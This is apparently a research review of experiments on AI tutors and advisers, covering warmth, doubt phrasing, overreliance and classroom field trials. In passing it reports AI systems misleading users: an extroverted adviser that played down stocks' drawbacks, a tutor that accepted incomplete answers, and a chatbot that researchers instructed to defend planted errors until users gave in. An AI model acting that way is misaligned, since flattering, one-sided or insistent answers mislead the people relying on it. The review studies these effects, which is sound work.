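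In a larger study, *How can we … examine the impact of interactions with LLM chatbot tutors*, Ennion (2025) gave 150 sixth-form students very hard maths questions and help from a real teacher, an AI tutor or the open web. The main outcomes are measures of effort and perseverance, such as how many questions students attempt. Ennion had collected the data by August 2025 and was starting the analysis. A real teacher differs from an AI in much more than the label, so the results won't isolate the effect of the tutor's identity.

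### Chatting compared with reading

Chatting with a tutor takes longer than reading a page of text and makes the student do more. In *Ruffle&Riley*, Schmucker, Xia and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra time is worthwhile. Their tutor has two characters, both run by GPT-4. Ruffle plays a student who asks the learner to explain the lesson, and Riley plays a professor who helps when the learner gets stuck or says something wrong.

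In the first of two online experiments, 100 adults studied a 640-word biology text about the parts of a cell. Some only read it, some also answered review questions from a simple chatbot that gave brief feedback and a model answer, and some also explained the text to Ruffle. Schmucker and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks or might have looked up answers, which left 58.

| Version | People | Average time | Test score, out of 7 |
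|---|---|---|---|
| Reading only | 15 | 4 minutes | 5.07 |
| Chatbot with a teacher's questions | 7 | 11 minutes | 4.14 |
| Chatbot with GPT-4's questions | 15 | 12 minutes | 4.67 |
| Ruffle&Riley | 21 | 18 minutes | 5.19 |

The scores didn't differ significantly. People who used Ruffle&Riley enjoyed it more than people enjoyed the simple chatbots, and they rated it as more helpful for understanding and remembering the lesson.

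The last two rows are the best available comparison of free conversation with a fixed exchange, because both tutors asked the same questions. Free conversation was ahead by about 0.4 standard deviations, but the sample was so small that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly −0.25 to 1.1. The conversation also took 50 percent longer.

The second experiment compared Ruffle&Riley with reading alone and added questions that required deeper understanding. Of another 100 participants, 72 remained after the same checks. The readers averaged 5.5 minutes and improved by 2.16 points out of 6 between a test before the lesson and one after it. The Ruffle&Riley group averaged 20.8 minutes and improved by 1.94 points. The difference is −0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from about −0.6 to 0.3. The conversation could have had a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely,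 and readers could have gone through the text about three more times in the minutes they saved. Participants took the second test right after the lesson, so the experiment didn't measure whether explaining something to Ruffle helps people remember it a week later.

This experiment gives only weak support to the fluency account, in which a smooth dialogue makes people feel that they know more than they do. Both groups rated their knowledge before and after the lesson, but gave both ratings at the end. The Ruffle&Riley group rated their knowledge after the lesson higher than the readers did (4.00 against 3.21 out of 7), but they also rated their earlier knowledge higher (2.35 against 1.74). Their perceived increase was 1.65 points, hardly more than the readers' 1.47. The conversation may have made people more confident about the subject in general, or that group may have been more confident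 from the start.

An encouraging manner may have weakened the teaching. The prompts told both characters to keep the conversation positive, and Schmucker and colleagues found that the system often accepted incomplete explanations. For example, it would move on when a learner mentioned cellular respiration without naming its inputs and outputs. The researchers don't attribute this to the encouragement, and GPT-4 may have been a lenient marker anyway, but an instruction to stay positive could also make a tutor more likely to accept a partly correct answer.

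*Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) compared two chatbots that helped university instructors with their teaching, one that asked questions and one that gave explanations as a narrative. Instructors who were optimistic about AI tended to prefer the questions, while more cautious instructors preferred the narrative.

*GPT-4 as a Homework Tutor Can Improve Student Engagement and Learning Outcomes* (Vanzo, Pal Chowdhury and Sachan, 2025) reports the longest of these comparisons, an eight-week trial at a school in Verona. The researchers randomly assigned 76 students of English to ordinary homework or to homework in the form of a chat with GPT-4. All the students attended the same lessons with the same teacher. They took a 24-question multiple-choice test before the trial and another after it.

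| Students | Effect of chat homework on learning (*d*) | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Third year, median age 16 (39) | 0.603 | 0.044 |
| Fifth year, median age 18 (37) | −0.004 | 0.505 |
| All (76) | 0.251 | 0.156 |

Students found the chat homework more interesting (*d* = 0.59), and 32 of the 35 who answered the question wanted to keep the tutor. The other three were in their final year. Interest did not decline significantly over the trial, so novelty is a less likely explanation than it was for the robot tutor.

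The learning results are weaker than the paper's title implies. Vanzo and colleagues tested only for a benefit, and a test that also allowed for harm would give a p-value of about 0.09 for the third year. The difference between the third-year and fifth-year results could be chance. If it is real, a likely reason is that third-year homework consisted of grammar exercises much like the test, while fifth-year students mostly wrote about history and literature.

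Even a solid gain would be weak evidence that the chat format helped, because students with ordinary homework typed their answers into a website and got no feedback, while GPT-4 corrected every answer and let students try again. Vanzo and colleagues note that the third-year gain is about as large as the one earlier research found for marking homework compared with leaving it unmarked. A formal program that marked the exercises and showed the corrections might have done as well.

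They also suggest that the tutor helped weaker students catch up, because students with lower initial scores improved more. Some of that would happen with any teaching method, since students who were unlucky on the first test tend to do better on the second, and high scorers have less room to improve. A somewhat weaker version of the same pattern appeared with ordinary homework.

Students did write more in the chat, typically 143 words compared with 74 in ordinary homework. Third-year students who typed more also learned more, and in an analysis that included both the number of words and the type of homework, only the number of words significantly predicted learning. Among people who finished the Ruffle&Riley conversation, those who wrote more also gained more (a correlation of 0.40). A chat may help when it gets students to put things into their own words, but keen students probably write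 more and learn more with any kind of homework. *ReLay* (2026) gave 50 people plain-language summaries of research, some as fixed text and some with a chatbot they could question. Neither the number nor the length of people's messages predicted how much better they understood the interactive summaries, although a study of that size could easily miss a weak relationship.

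## Experiments on trust and acceptance of wrong answers

Tutoring experiments usually score what students get right. To test whether a friendly manner makes people believe mistakes, researchers also have to control the system's errors. Yazan and colleagues did this in an experiment published in May 2026, the most direct test so far of whether warmth increases overreliance.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

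The 199 participants, whose average age was 46, answered six multiple-choice questions about obscure facts. Every question page displayed the chatbot's answer. Participants could ask the chatbot more, click a button for a web search, or use any other website or AI tool. One question asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress. The chatbot's wrong answer was the *Anopheles* mosquito, which spreads malaria but doesn't eat people.

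The researchers ran the neutral chatbot on each question until they had one right and one wrong answer. The warm chatbot then rewrote both in its own style. The researchers trimmed a few words and links so that right and wrong answers looked alike. Each participant saw only warm or only neutral answers, and three randomly chosen questions came with a wrong answer.

Participants rated the warm answers at 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral ones at 4.78. Even the neutral chatbot scored above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a mildly warm one. A cold chatbot might have produced a larger contrast.

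The researchers had participants install a browser extension rather than asking them whether they had checked an answer. The extension recorded the address of each page they opened between the first question and the last, but not what they did there. Participants could delete addresses from the record, and some may have avoided being recorded by using another browser window. Many people quit the study when they learned about the extension, so those who stayed may be less cautious than average.

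The main finding concerns the wrong answers. Yazan and colleagues used a statistical model that adds up the influences on a person's choice to give a total, *x*, and then converts the total into a probability:

probability of agreeing = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*))

With the neutral chatbot, a typical participant had a 35 percent chance of agreeing with a wrong answer to a typical question (*x* = −0.60). The warm style added 0.72 to *x* (p = 0.030), bringing it to 0.12 and raising the chance to 53 percent. The increase is about as large as the difference between someone with average trust in chatbots and someone whose trust is one standard deviation higher.

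The estimate is imprecise. If the neutral figure stays at 35 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the warm figure runs from about 37 to 68 percent. The 18-point rise also applies only to a typical participant, who was close to undecided. Many participants were inclined to accept or reject nearly everything, and a change of tone can't affect their decisions much. The same coefficients imply an average rise of roughly 10 points across everyone in the study.

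### More belief in errors or more agreement in general

Yazan and colleagues think that warmth works on people who are uncertain. A wrong answer conflicts with what people find elsewhere, they have to choose between sources, and the friendly tone tips them towards the chatbot. If this is right, warmth should have much less effect on right answers, which other sources tend to confirm. The same conversion, applied to the other models in the paper, shows whether it did:

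| Chance for a typical participant and question | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a wrong answer | 35% | 53% | 0.030 |
| Agrees with a right answer | 75% | 85% | 0.057 |
| Finds the right answer when the chatbot is wrong | 15% | 12% | 0.347 |

Warmth added 0.66 to *x* for right answers and 0.72 for wrong ones. The percentages differ more than these coefficients only because people already accepted most of the right answers. The gap of 0.06 between the coefficients is negligible, since each has a standard error of about a third. One p-value is just below 0.05 and the other just above it, which doesn't show that the two effects differ. Yazan and colleagues report no direct test of whether warmth affected wrong answers more than right ones.

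The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more willing to accept whatever the chatbot told them. Overreliance rose and underreliance probably fell. Even this general effect isn't firmly established, because warmth did not reliably increase agreement in the model that combined all six questions (p = 0.077).

The extra agreement with wrong answers did not clearly make people less accurate. This could be because each question had four options, so some people who chose the chatbot's wrong answer might otherwise have chosen a different wrong one. But accuracy may still have fallen, because accuracy in the warm condition, estimated at 12 percent, could be anywhere from about 7 to 19 percent.

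Whether warmth does more good than harm depends heavily on how often the system is wrong. If an assistant answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and people respond to warmth as the table indicates, they would accept about ten more right answers and one more wrong one. For most homework that would be a net benefit, but it could be a net harm if the wrong answer is a dangerous drug dose. This calculation assumes that the friendly version makes no more mistakes than the neutral one. The experiment guaranteed this by fixing the answers in advance, but a model trained to be warm may make more mistakes.

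Warmth did not measurably change how often people checked answers. Checking seemed to depend mostly on personal habit, since 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. Because these habits were so strong, the study could have missed even a large effect of tone. It therefore provides no clear evidence for the argument, borrowed from the stereotype content model, that warmth makes people less wary and so less likely to check.

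People who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages to check the answers were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen each wrong answer because it was the most common misleading answer in search results, so a quick search could easily have turned up a page that agreed with the chatbot. One question, about when a country first recognized internet access as a basic human right, was debatable even for a careful reader. The official answer was 2009, in France, but the chatbot's "wrong" answer was 2000, the year Estonia gave internet access a legal basis.

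Another problem is that the statistical model adjusts for participants' trust in chatbots, their confidence in each answer and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. Participants reported all of these after seeing the chatbot's answers, so the warm tone could already have affected them. If a friendly answer makes a question seem easy for the chatbot, the model attributes part of the effect of warmth to perceived difficulty. Comparing agreement rates between the two randomly assigned groups without these adjustments would avoid this.

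Yazan and colleagues call the influence of warmth subconscious, partly because only seven participants mentioned it when asked how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot. Four of the seven held the warmth against the chatbot, including one who wrote that the chatbot was "frequently incorrect despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor". But each participant saw only one chatbot, with no cooler version for comparison, so people may have noticed the tone without thinking it worth mentioning.

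### When a chat seems more credible than an article

Grice's theory suggests that people assume a conversation partner is truthful. If so, the chat format could raise acceptance of wrong answers even without warmth. Anderl and colleagues tested the format in 2024 in two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people. Participants rated the credibility of short passages on general knowledge on scales from 1 to 7. Half the passages were accurate, and half contained factual errors or contradictions.

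In both experiments, people were worse at telling accurate passages from flawed ones when a voice assistant spoke them than when an encyclopedia page displayed them. People also did worse with a text chatbot, which is closer to most AI tutors, than with the encyclopedia in the second experiment (p = 0.029), but the difference was not statistically significant in the first (p = 0.212). Removing the ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia brands made no difference, so the reputation of those products doesn't explain the results.

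The researchers also measured several possible reasons, which helps compare theories. The text chatbot gave people a much stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being (3.72 against 2.49 out of 7 in the first experiment). It was no easier to understand than the encyclopedia page, which counts against the fluency account. Contrary to social agency theory, people felt more social presence but reported about the same mental effort, 85 out of 100 with the chatbot and 86 with the encyclopedia. Lindhaus and colleagues found much the same with their text about the eye.

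Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero found a similar pattern with health information. On average, people rated a text as equally credible whether it appeared as an online article or as a conversation with a language model. But they rated false texts as more credible in the conversation, and also in a forum discussion between people. This suggests that the effect comes from the conversational format rather than from any special faith in AI. Yazan and colleagues, by contrast, found that warmth raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. A conversational format may make people worse at spotting errors, while a warm tone may make them more likely to agree with any answer. The experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explains the different results.

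All these results are ratings, so they don't show whether people would act on a false passage. Participants in the 2024 experiments had no decision to make, and nothing depended on whether they were right.

### How expressions of doubt change what people do

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested the phrase "I'm not sure, but" with 404 people, using answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing from July 2023. The phrase is conversational and makes a machine sound a little like a person, so if human-like wording always increased reliance, it should make people accept more answers. Current models can give far better answers, but the experiment is still one of the few to measure both what people did and what they said about trust.

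Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine and could use any source they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional "AI system A", four of which were wrong. In one group, half of the answers opened with a first-person doubt such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half opened with an impersonal doubt such as "It's not clear, but it seems". These openings appeared at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

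The design allows a calculation that separates acceptance of wrong answers from acceptance of right ones. With two options per question and half of the system's answers wrong,

acceptance of wrong answers = agreement rate − accuracy + 50%

The last column below uses this formula. Its figures are approximate, because the agreement and accuracy figures are themselves estimates from a statistical model.

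| Group | Agreed with the system | Answered correctly | Accepted wrong answers (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58% | 74% | 34% |
| AI without doubts | 81% | 64% | 67% |
| AI with impersonal doubts | 78% | 68% | 60% |
| AI with first-person doubts | 75% | 73% | 52% |

First-person expressions of doubt lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy, and both changes were statistically significant. By the same calculation, people in all three AI groups accepted about 95 percent or more of the right answers. The expressions of doubt therefore seem to have reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance, even though they accompanied both right and wrong answers.

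A likely explanation is that the doubts prompted people to check the answers themselves. In the group with first-person doubts, participants reported searching the internet for 34 percent of the doubtful answers and 23 percent of the others. Searching tends to show whether an answer is right, so a doubt placed at random can still help, whereas a cheerful opening gives people no reason to check.

People in the group without AI gave the same wrong answer as the system about a third of the time, so about half of the 67 percent agreement in the second row would have happened anyway.

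Kim and colleagues emphasize the advantage of first-person over impersonal doubts, but the groups shown each kind did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, impersonal doubts produced the larger drop in agreement, from 85 to 71 percent on the answers that contained them. First-person doubts lowered it from 80 to 73 percent, which was not significant. Hearing "I'm not sure" several times may have made people more cautious about all of the system's answers, including the confident ones.

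What participants said about trust matched their behaviour poorly. They rated the system almost equally trustworthy whether it expressed first-person doubts (3.86 out of 5) or no doubts (3.90). Only their willingness to use it dropped, from 3.25 to 2.91, so asking about trustworthiness alone would have missed the effect of the doubts. Participants also said they had drawn on the linked sources for around two-thirds of the answers, but they clicked a link for only about one-third.

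First-person doubts didn't make the system seem more human either. What the system expressed about itself seems to have mattered more than whether it used the word "I". In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4 percent of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68 percent when it began with the more neutral "I would answer it's", and 96 percent when it began "I am certain it's". The least and most confident openings are both in the first person and equally conversational, so a designer who wants a friendly tutor can keep the "I" and still let the tutor express doubt.

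### Financial advisers with a personality

An adviser's manner could matter more when people are choosing what to do than when they are looking up a fact. On this point, Yazan and colleagues most prominently cite *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025). The paper's data don't establish the claim in its abstract that people had more emotional trust in an extroverted adviser "even though those agents provided worse advice".

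The researchers ran the study in late 2024 with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model even then, as the adviser. Each participant played an investor with a given set of preferences, such as steady income from established companies, and discussed four stocks with the adviser before ranking them. An expert had already ranked the stocks for that investor. Each participant did this once with an extroverted adviser and once with a conscientious one. Of the participants, 31 provided usable data.

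The average correlation between the participants' rankings and the expert's was 0.12 with the extroverted adviser and 0.26 with the conscientious one. Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for this difference of 0.14, but a rough calculation suggests that chance could easily have produced it. If people ranked the four items at random, their correlations would have a standard deviation of 0.58. With about 30 people per adviser, the difference between the two averages would then have a standard error of around 0.15.

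The finding about emotional trust is also fragile. Among all participants, the two advisers scored about the same (5.15 and 5.04 out of 7, p = 0.600). The difference was significant only among people whose preferences both advisers had recorded fairly well, a subgroup of just 17, judging by the published averages. Participants rated the two advisers almost equally on competence. There is stronger evidence that they were more willing to use the extroverted adviser again (5.46 against 4.89, p = 0.005), though the researchers compared the advisers on seven questions, which raises the chance of a false positive.

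Even a solid difference between the advisers would not have isolated the effect of tone, because they differed in what they told people as well as in how they spoke. The extroverted adviser tended to stress a stock's strengths and pass over serious drawbacks, so its clients had worse information. This is a real risk of giving a model a cheerful personality, because the prompt may make the content more cheerful too. The "conscientious" prompt also asked for high neuroticism, and some participants found that adviser less confident.

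*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) separated manner from content much more carefully. In this preregistered experiment from September 2026, 240 American investors ranked three anonymous drug companies, discussed them with an AI adviser built on GPT-5.4, and ranked them again. The researchers chose companies that were all reasonable investments and rotated which ranking the adviser argued for, regardless of the participant's own choice.

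For half the participants, the adviser matched its style to their answers on a personality questionnaire. An extrovert, for example, got exclamation marks and emojis. The other half got plain statements in a flat tone. Independently of this, half the participants had an adviser that tailored its arguments to their job, age, income, household and values. The facts about the companies and the order of the arguments were the same in every version.

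| | Changed their ranking | Average movement towards the adviser's ranking (maximum 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Flat style | 40.8% | 1.25 |
| Matched style | 53.3% | 1.22 |
| No tailoring | 35.0% | 0.98 |
| Tailored arguments | 59.2% | 1.48 |

Tailoring roughly doubled the odds that people moved further towards the adviser's ranking, even though that ranking was arbitrary. Matching the style may have led more people to reconsider, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple tests (p = 0.351). People given a matched style also moved no closer to the adviser's ranking than people given a flat one (last column).

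This is the best current evidence that manner alone has a limited effect on decisions, but it is only an indirect test of warmth. Matching gave reserved people a reserved adviser, so averaging the results may have hidden any effect of friendliness. The adviser also argued openly for a position over several rounds. People may judge a case on its merits when an adviser argues it at length, and be more influenced by friendliness when they see a single short answer to a trivia question.

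Again, participants' behaviour changed, but neither tailoring nor matching detectably altered their ratings of the adviser's quality, correctness, intelligence, likeability or trustworthiness. Participants given tailored arguments did report being more influenced, so they had some awareness of the effect. Rahman and colleagues measured influence rather than overreliance, since none of the rankings was wrong, and a person who found that the tailored arguments fitted their circumstances may have had good reason to switch.

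### Planted errors in student-like tasks

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people from two universities work that resembles coursework. This makes the experiment relevant to tutoring, although it did not vary the assistant's tone. Participants ranked 15 items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article and planned a trip to Copenhagen, with 15 minutes for each task. They used a GPT-4 chatbot that the researchers had loaded with plausible errors, including 11 in the article summary and 20 in the travel advice. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors if challenged.

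For the summary and trip tasks, overreliance was the share of planted errors that remained in the participant's final work. For the survival tasks, it was how much worse people ranked the items with the chatbot than without it. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting, and the researchers looked for sequences of these actions that were associated with high or low scores.

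People who kept few errors tended to read the task before turning to the chatbot, and they edited what they pasted. In the survival task, they read the chatbot's advice and then ranked the items on their own, while people with high overreliance went back to the chatbot for item after item. During trip planning, the people who copied the most pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs.

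Some of these results are close to true by definition, since a person who pastes a paragraph containing a planted error keeps the error unless they fix it. The researchers also had many chances to find patterns, because their software produced 154 clusters of behaviour, and some of the clusters they interpreted came from fewer than ten people. The results are a reasonable list of warning signs to test in a new study, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have too little data to predict who will rely too much on AI.

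Some participants with high overreliance doubted the chatbot and paused to ask questions, such as why salt tablets would be useful, but then gave in. One wrote, "I discussed with it the reasons for my disagreement, and it convinced me." Asking the chatbot to defend its answer felt like checking, but it only produced more text from the same source. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that people with high trust in chatbots were more likely to question the experiment's chatbot and less likely to look elsewhere. A tutor that invites follow-up questions may encourage this habit, even though such questions are useful when the tutor is right.

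### From trivia and stocks to students

Students could be more or less vulnerable to a friendly tutor's mistakes than these participants were. A trivia player can't work out by reasoning which tigress killed the most people, so they have to trust some source. A student who is given a wrong step in a proof can often find the mistake by following the reasoning, but beginners, who most need a tutor, lack the knowledge to do this. Feeling knowledgeable may not help much. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, participants who considered themselves more familiar with a topic were more likely to accept the chatbot's wrong answers, though they rated their familiarity after seeing those answers.

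The error rates are also unrealistic. Participants who get a wrong answer half the time will probably notice that something is wrong, but a student whose tutor has been right for weeks has little reason to check the next explanation. People might therefore accept a larger share of a good tutor's rare mistakes than of a bad chatbot's frequent ones, in which case a laboratory test with many errors would underestimate the problem.

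Mistakes in tutoring may be of a different kind. In all these experiments, the system made the error and the person had to decide whether to accept it, whereas in tutoring the student often makes the error and the tutor fails to correct it. People have less reason to question an answer they produced themselves, especially if a friendly tutor responds with "Nice work!" None of the experiments on warmth tested this, although praise and encouragement are most common just after a student answers.

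A trivia player who accepts a wrong answer also loses only one question, whereas a student may build the next month's work on it or forget it by the next morning. The researchers in these studies collected answers or ratings during the session and did not test later what participants still believed. The experiments can therefore show that tone or format affects what people accept in the moment, but not whether a student goes on believing a false explanation or how a friendly manner affects what the student can do alone.

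## Field trials and usage records of AI tutors

Several teams have tested what school and university students can do alone after working with an AI tutor, and others have recorded how often students use one over a term or a year. These studies give some evidence on whether students come to depend on AI tutors, and whether any dependence comes from the tutor's tone or from how much of the work it does for them.

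### Plain and guarded GPT-4 in a Turkish high school

The best-known trial took place at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reported results for nearly a thousand students in about fifty classes, who had four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students worked through practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both the practice and the exam counted towards grades.

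Only the practice period differed between groups. Some classes used their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 had instructions to tutor the student and "follow the student's instructions carefully". A third group had "GPT Tutor", whose prompt contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes. The prompt also included instructions to ask for the student's own work first, give small hints, never reveal the full solution, and be encouraging.

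The original working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the following estimates, adjusted for students' previous grades:

| Average score, out of 100 | Books and notes | GPT Base | GPT Tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice problems, with help | 28.4 | 42.1 | 64.5 |
| Exam, without help | 32.1 | 26.7 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 percent and lowered exam scores by 17 percent. The size of the exam loss is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 3 to 30 percent. A preregistered comparison without adjustments put the loss at 3.5 points, or 11 percent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made almost no difference to the exam. Its exam estimate is more precise and rules out a benefit of more than about 0.08 standard deviations, so the guarded hints prevented harm without teaching students more than their books did.

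GPT Base's wrong methods clearly lowered students' practice scores but had no significant effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. If its mistakes had harmed learning by misleading students, exam scores should have fallen most on problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong. The researchers measured its accuracy by asking it "What is the answer?" ten times for each practice problem. It was right only 51 percent of the time, used a wrong method in 42 percent of its answers, and made an arithmetic slip in 8 percent.

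Bastani and colleagues conclude that students mainly used GPT Base as a "crutch", copying answers without working through the problems. Their estimates allow a rough check. On a problem that GPT-4 always solved correctly, the estimated loss in the exam was 3.5 points. Adding the average effect of each type of error gives

3.5 + (0.42 × 2.9) + (0.08 × 9.9) ≈ 5.5 points

which nearly matches the overall loss of 5.4. About two-thirds of the estimated harm would therefore have occurred even if GPT-4 had made no mistakes, although each figure in the sum is too imprecise for this to be more than a guide. A current model would solve nearly all of these school problems. By this calculation, that would remove only about a third of the harm, and students might copy even more if they knew the answers were right.

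The chat records also support the crutch explanation. Students asked "What is the answer?" or something similar in 31 percent of their opening messages to GPT Base. Students using GPT Tutor sent more messages, and by the fourth session they most often opened with an attempted answer.

Students who used GPT Base scored lower on the exam than the control group but did not think they had learned less or done worse. Students who used GPT Tutor rated their exam performance higher than the control group rated its own, although the two groups' scores were almost the same. They also found the practice period more useful. This is some of the best support so far for the fluency account, in which smooth help makes people feel more capable than they are. The students gave these ratings after the exam, so they were still more confident after facing hard questions. But they had also just done far better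 on the practice problems, which was a reasonable, if misleading, ground for confidence, and the tutor's instructions included telling them they were capable.

Students took the exam straight after practice, so this trial shows that they learned less from a session with GPT Base, but not that they lost existing skills or turned to AI more often afterwards. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring dependence, because people who give up sooner when working alone have more reason to go back to the AI.

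### Trials in which students learned more

Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, found that an AI tutor improved students' unaided test scores. They brought 334 university students to a laboratory in Berlin and gave them 25 minutes to study seven pages of an economics textbook. One group had only the text. A second also had a GPT-4 tutor throughout, and a third got the same tutor after 10 minutes of reading. Everyone then took a 25-question multiple-choice test without the text or the tutor and earned €0.25 for each correct answer.

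| Access to the tutor | Advantage over the text alone (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Either kind | 0.23 |
| All 25 minutes | 0.34 |
| Last 15 minutes only | 0.13 (not significant) |

Students with full access did better than those who had to wait, by 0.21 standard deviations, although the researchers had predicted that the delay would help by making students read first. The researchers call this difference significant in the paper's abstract, but the p-value was 0.066, so it could easily be due to chance. The overall benefit of 0.23 is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.02 to 0.43.

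Students with full access read for an average of 5.7 minutes before asking the chatbot anything, and their questions became more frequent as the session went on. Students who had to wait for access sent a burst of questions as soon as the chat opened. Fischer and colleagues think the delay interrupted learning because students had to save up their questions. That is plausible, but students with full access also had 10 more minutes to ask questions.

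Students' confidence again matched their learning poorly. Right after the test, they estimated how many questions they had answered correctly, and both groups with a tutor gave estimates about 0.2 standard deviations higher than the control group's. This difference was nearly the same for the group that gained 0.34 and the group that gained 0.13.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, reported a similar benefit among American undergraduates, who learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an analytical essay with or without AI. In the March 2026 version, AI access raised test scores by 0.25 standard deviations, and the gain remained a week later. The students used ordinary AI tools with no special safeguards. Contractor and Reyes supervised the sessions in person, and the students took the tests without AI.

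The third trial compared an AI tutor with human tutors. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM Team at Google and the education company Eedi, describes a seven-week trial with 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five British secondary schools. The AI tutor was LearnLM, a Google model fine-tuned for teaching. The students were already using Eedi's maths platform, which sets short multiple-choice units. When a student got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered help. For 91 students, this was a prewritten hint about that mistake. The other 74 chatted with a tutor, and the platform chose at random each time whether the tutor would be a person or LearnLM.

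A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted before the student saw it. The tutors approved 76.4 percent of the drafts unchanged or with edits of only one or two characters. They found five factual errors in 3,617 drafts.

| Percentage of students' answers that were correct | Prewritten hint | Human tutor | Supervised LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second try at the same question | 65.4 | 91.2 | 93.0 |
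| First question of the next unit | 56.2 | 60.7 | 66.2 |

The second row is the better measure of learning, because students answered that question before getting any help with the new topic. LearnLM's advantage over the prewritten hints is fairly convincing. The paper also describes a "clear advantage" over human tutors, but the 95 percent interval for this 5.5-percentage-point difference runs from −1.4 to 12.4. The safest reading is that supervised LearnLM did about as well as human tutors, and possibly better. The trial doesn't show how LearnLM would have done unsupervised, or what students remembered by the end of term, since they answered the question only a few minutes later.

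### Why the results differ

The Turkish and Berlin trials restricted their tutors in different ways, so their results need not conflict, even though unrestricted access did harm in Turkey and good in Berlin. The restricted tutor in Turkey withheld answers, while the one in Berlin withheld nothing after the first 10 minutes. Evidence that a waiting period is useless does not cast doubt on the value of giving hints in place of solutions.

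Students also had different reasons to use the AI. In Turkey, practice problems carried marks and GPT Base would supply the answers, so copying could improve a student's grade that day. In Berlin, students had nothing to hand in and only the later test earned them money, so the chatbot was useful mainly for explaining the text. Students on the British platform could not get answers to copy, because LearnLM had instructions not to reveal them and a person checked its messages.

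Contractor and Reyes's experiment complicates this explanation. AI could write their students' essays for them, and the students still learned more. This may be because the tests measured knowledge of facts and concepts. The researchers attribute part of the gain to students spending less time writing and more time looking for information, which should help on such tests. In mathematics, students acquire much of the skill that the exam tests by working through problems, so an AI that does the algebra for them removes that practice. By the same reasoning, students who let AI write their essays might learn more about the topic and less about writing.

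This account fits all four trials, but researchers came to it after seeing the results, and the trials differ in many other ways. The students' ages ranged from about 13 to adulthood, and the comparison groups had different resources. The account also doesn't explain why guarded hints produced no gain over books in Turkey, while LearnLM, with very similar instructions, did better than prewritten hints. The reason could be that LearnLM was a newer model, that it had a human supervisor, or that it offered help only after a student had made a mistake.

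A direct test would use one group of students and one model, and vary only whether the tutor gives full solutions and whether the practice counts towards a grade. If the explanation is right, full solutions should do the most harm when the practice is graded.

### A gain from choosing better problems

A trial in Taiwan improved learning by changing how practice problems were sequenced while keeping the chatbot the same. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, interviewed two of the trial's researchers, Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung. Their team ran a five-month Python course for students from 10 high schools in Taipei. All the students had the same AI tutor, which gave guidance but no answers. Half got practice problems in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose when to raise the difficulty, based on students' code, solution attempts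 and conversations with the tutor.

The group with tailored sequences scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on the final exam. Both groups had the same tutor, so the difference came from the tailoring rather than the tutor's conversational style.

The researchers say that by some estimates the gain equals six to nine months of extra learning, which is surprisingly large for a five-month course. Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news outlet, that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The gain in standard deviations is easier to interpret. It is small by the usual rule of thumb, but it was achieved at little cost.

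The algorithm may have worked mainly by getting students to practise for longer. According to The Hechinger Report, students with tailored sequences spent about an hour on each module, roughly twice as long as the others. Well-chosen problems may have kept them interested, or harder problems may have taken more time. A future trial could separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of extra practice by giving a third group the fixed sequence with enough additional problems to fill the hour.

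The benefit was larger for students new to Python, and students with experience did just as well with the fixed order. The nearly 800 students had all volunteered for an optional course that could strengthen a university application, so less motivated students might respond differently.

### The tone of the tutors in these trials

None of these tutoring trials varied warmth on its own, so they cannot show whether it makes students dependent. The Turkish trial comes closest to a comparison of tone, because only GPT Tutor had instructions to be encouraging. Students with GPT Tutor did better on the exam than those with GPT Base, but GPT Tutor also had the correct answers and gave hints instead of revealing them. The result shows that an encouraging tutor can avoid the harm that GPT Base caused, but a cold tutor with the same hints might have done better or worse.

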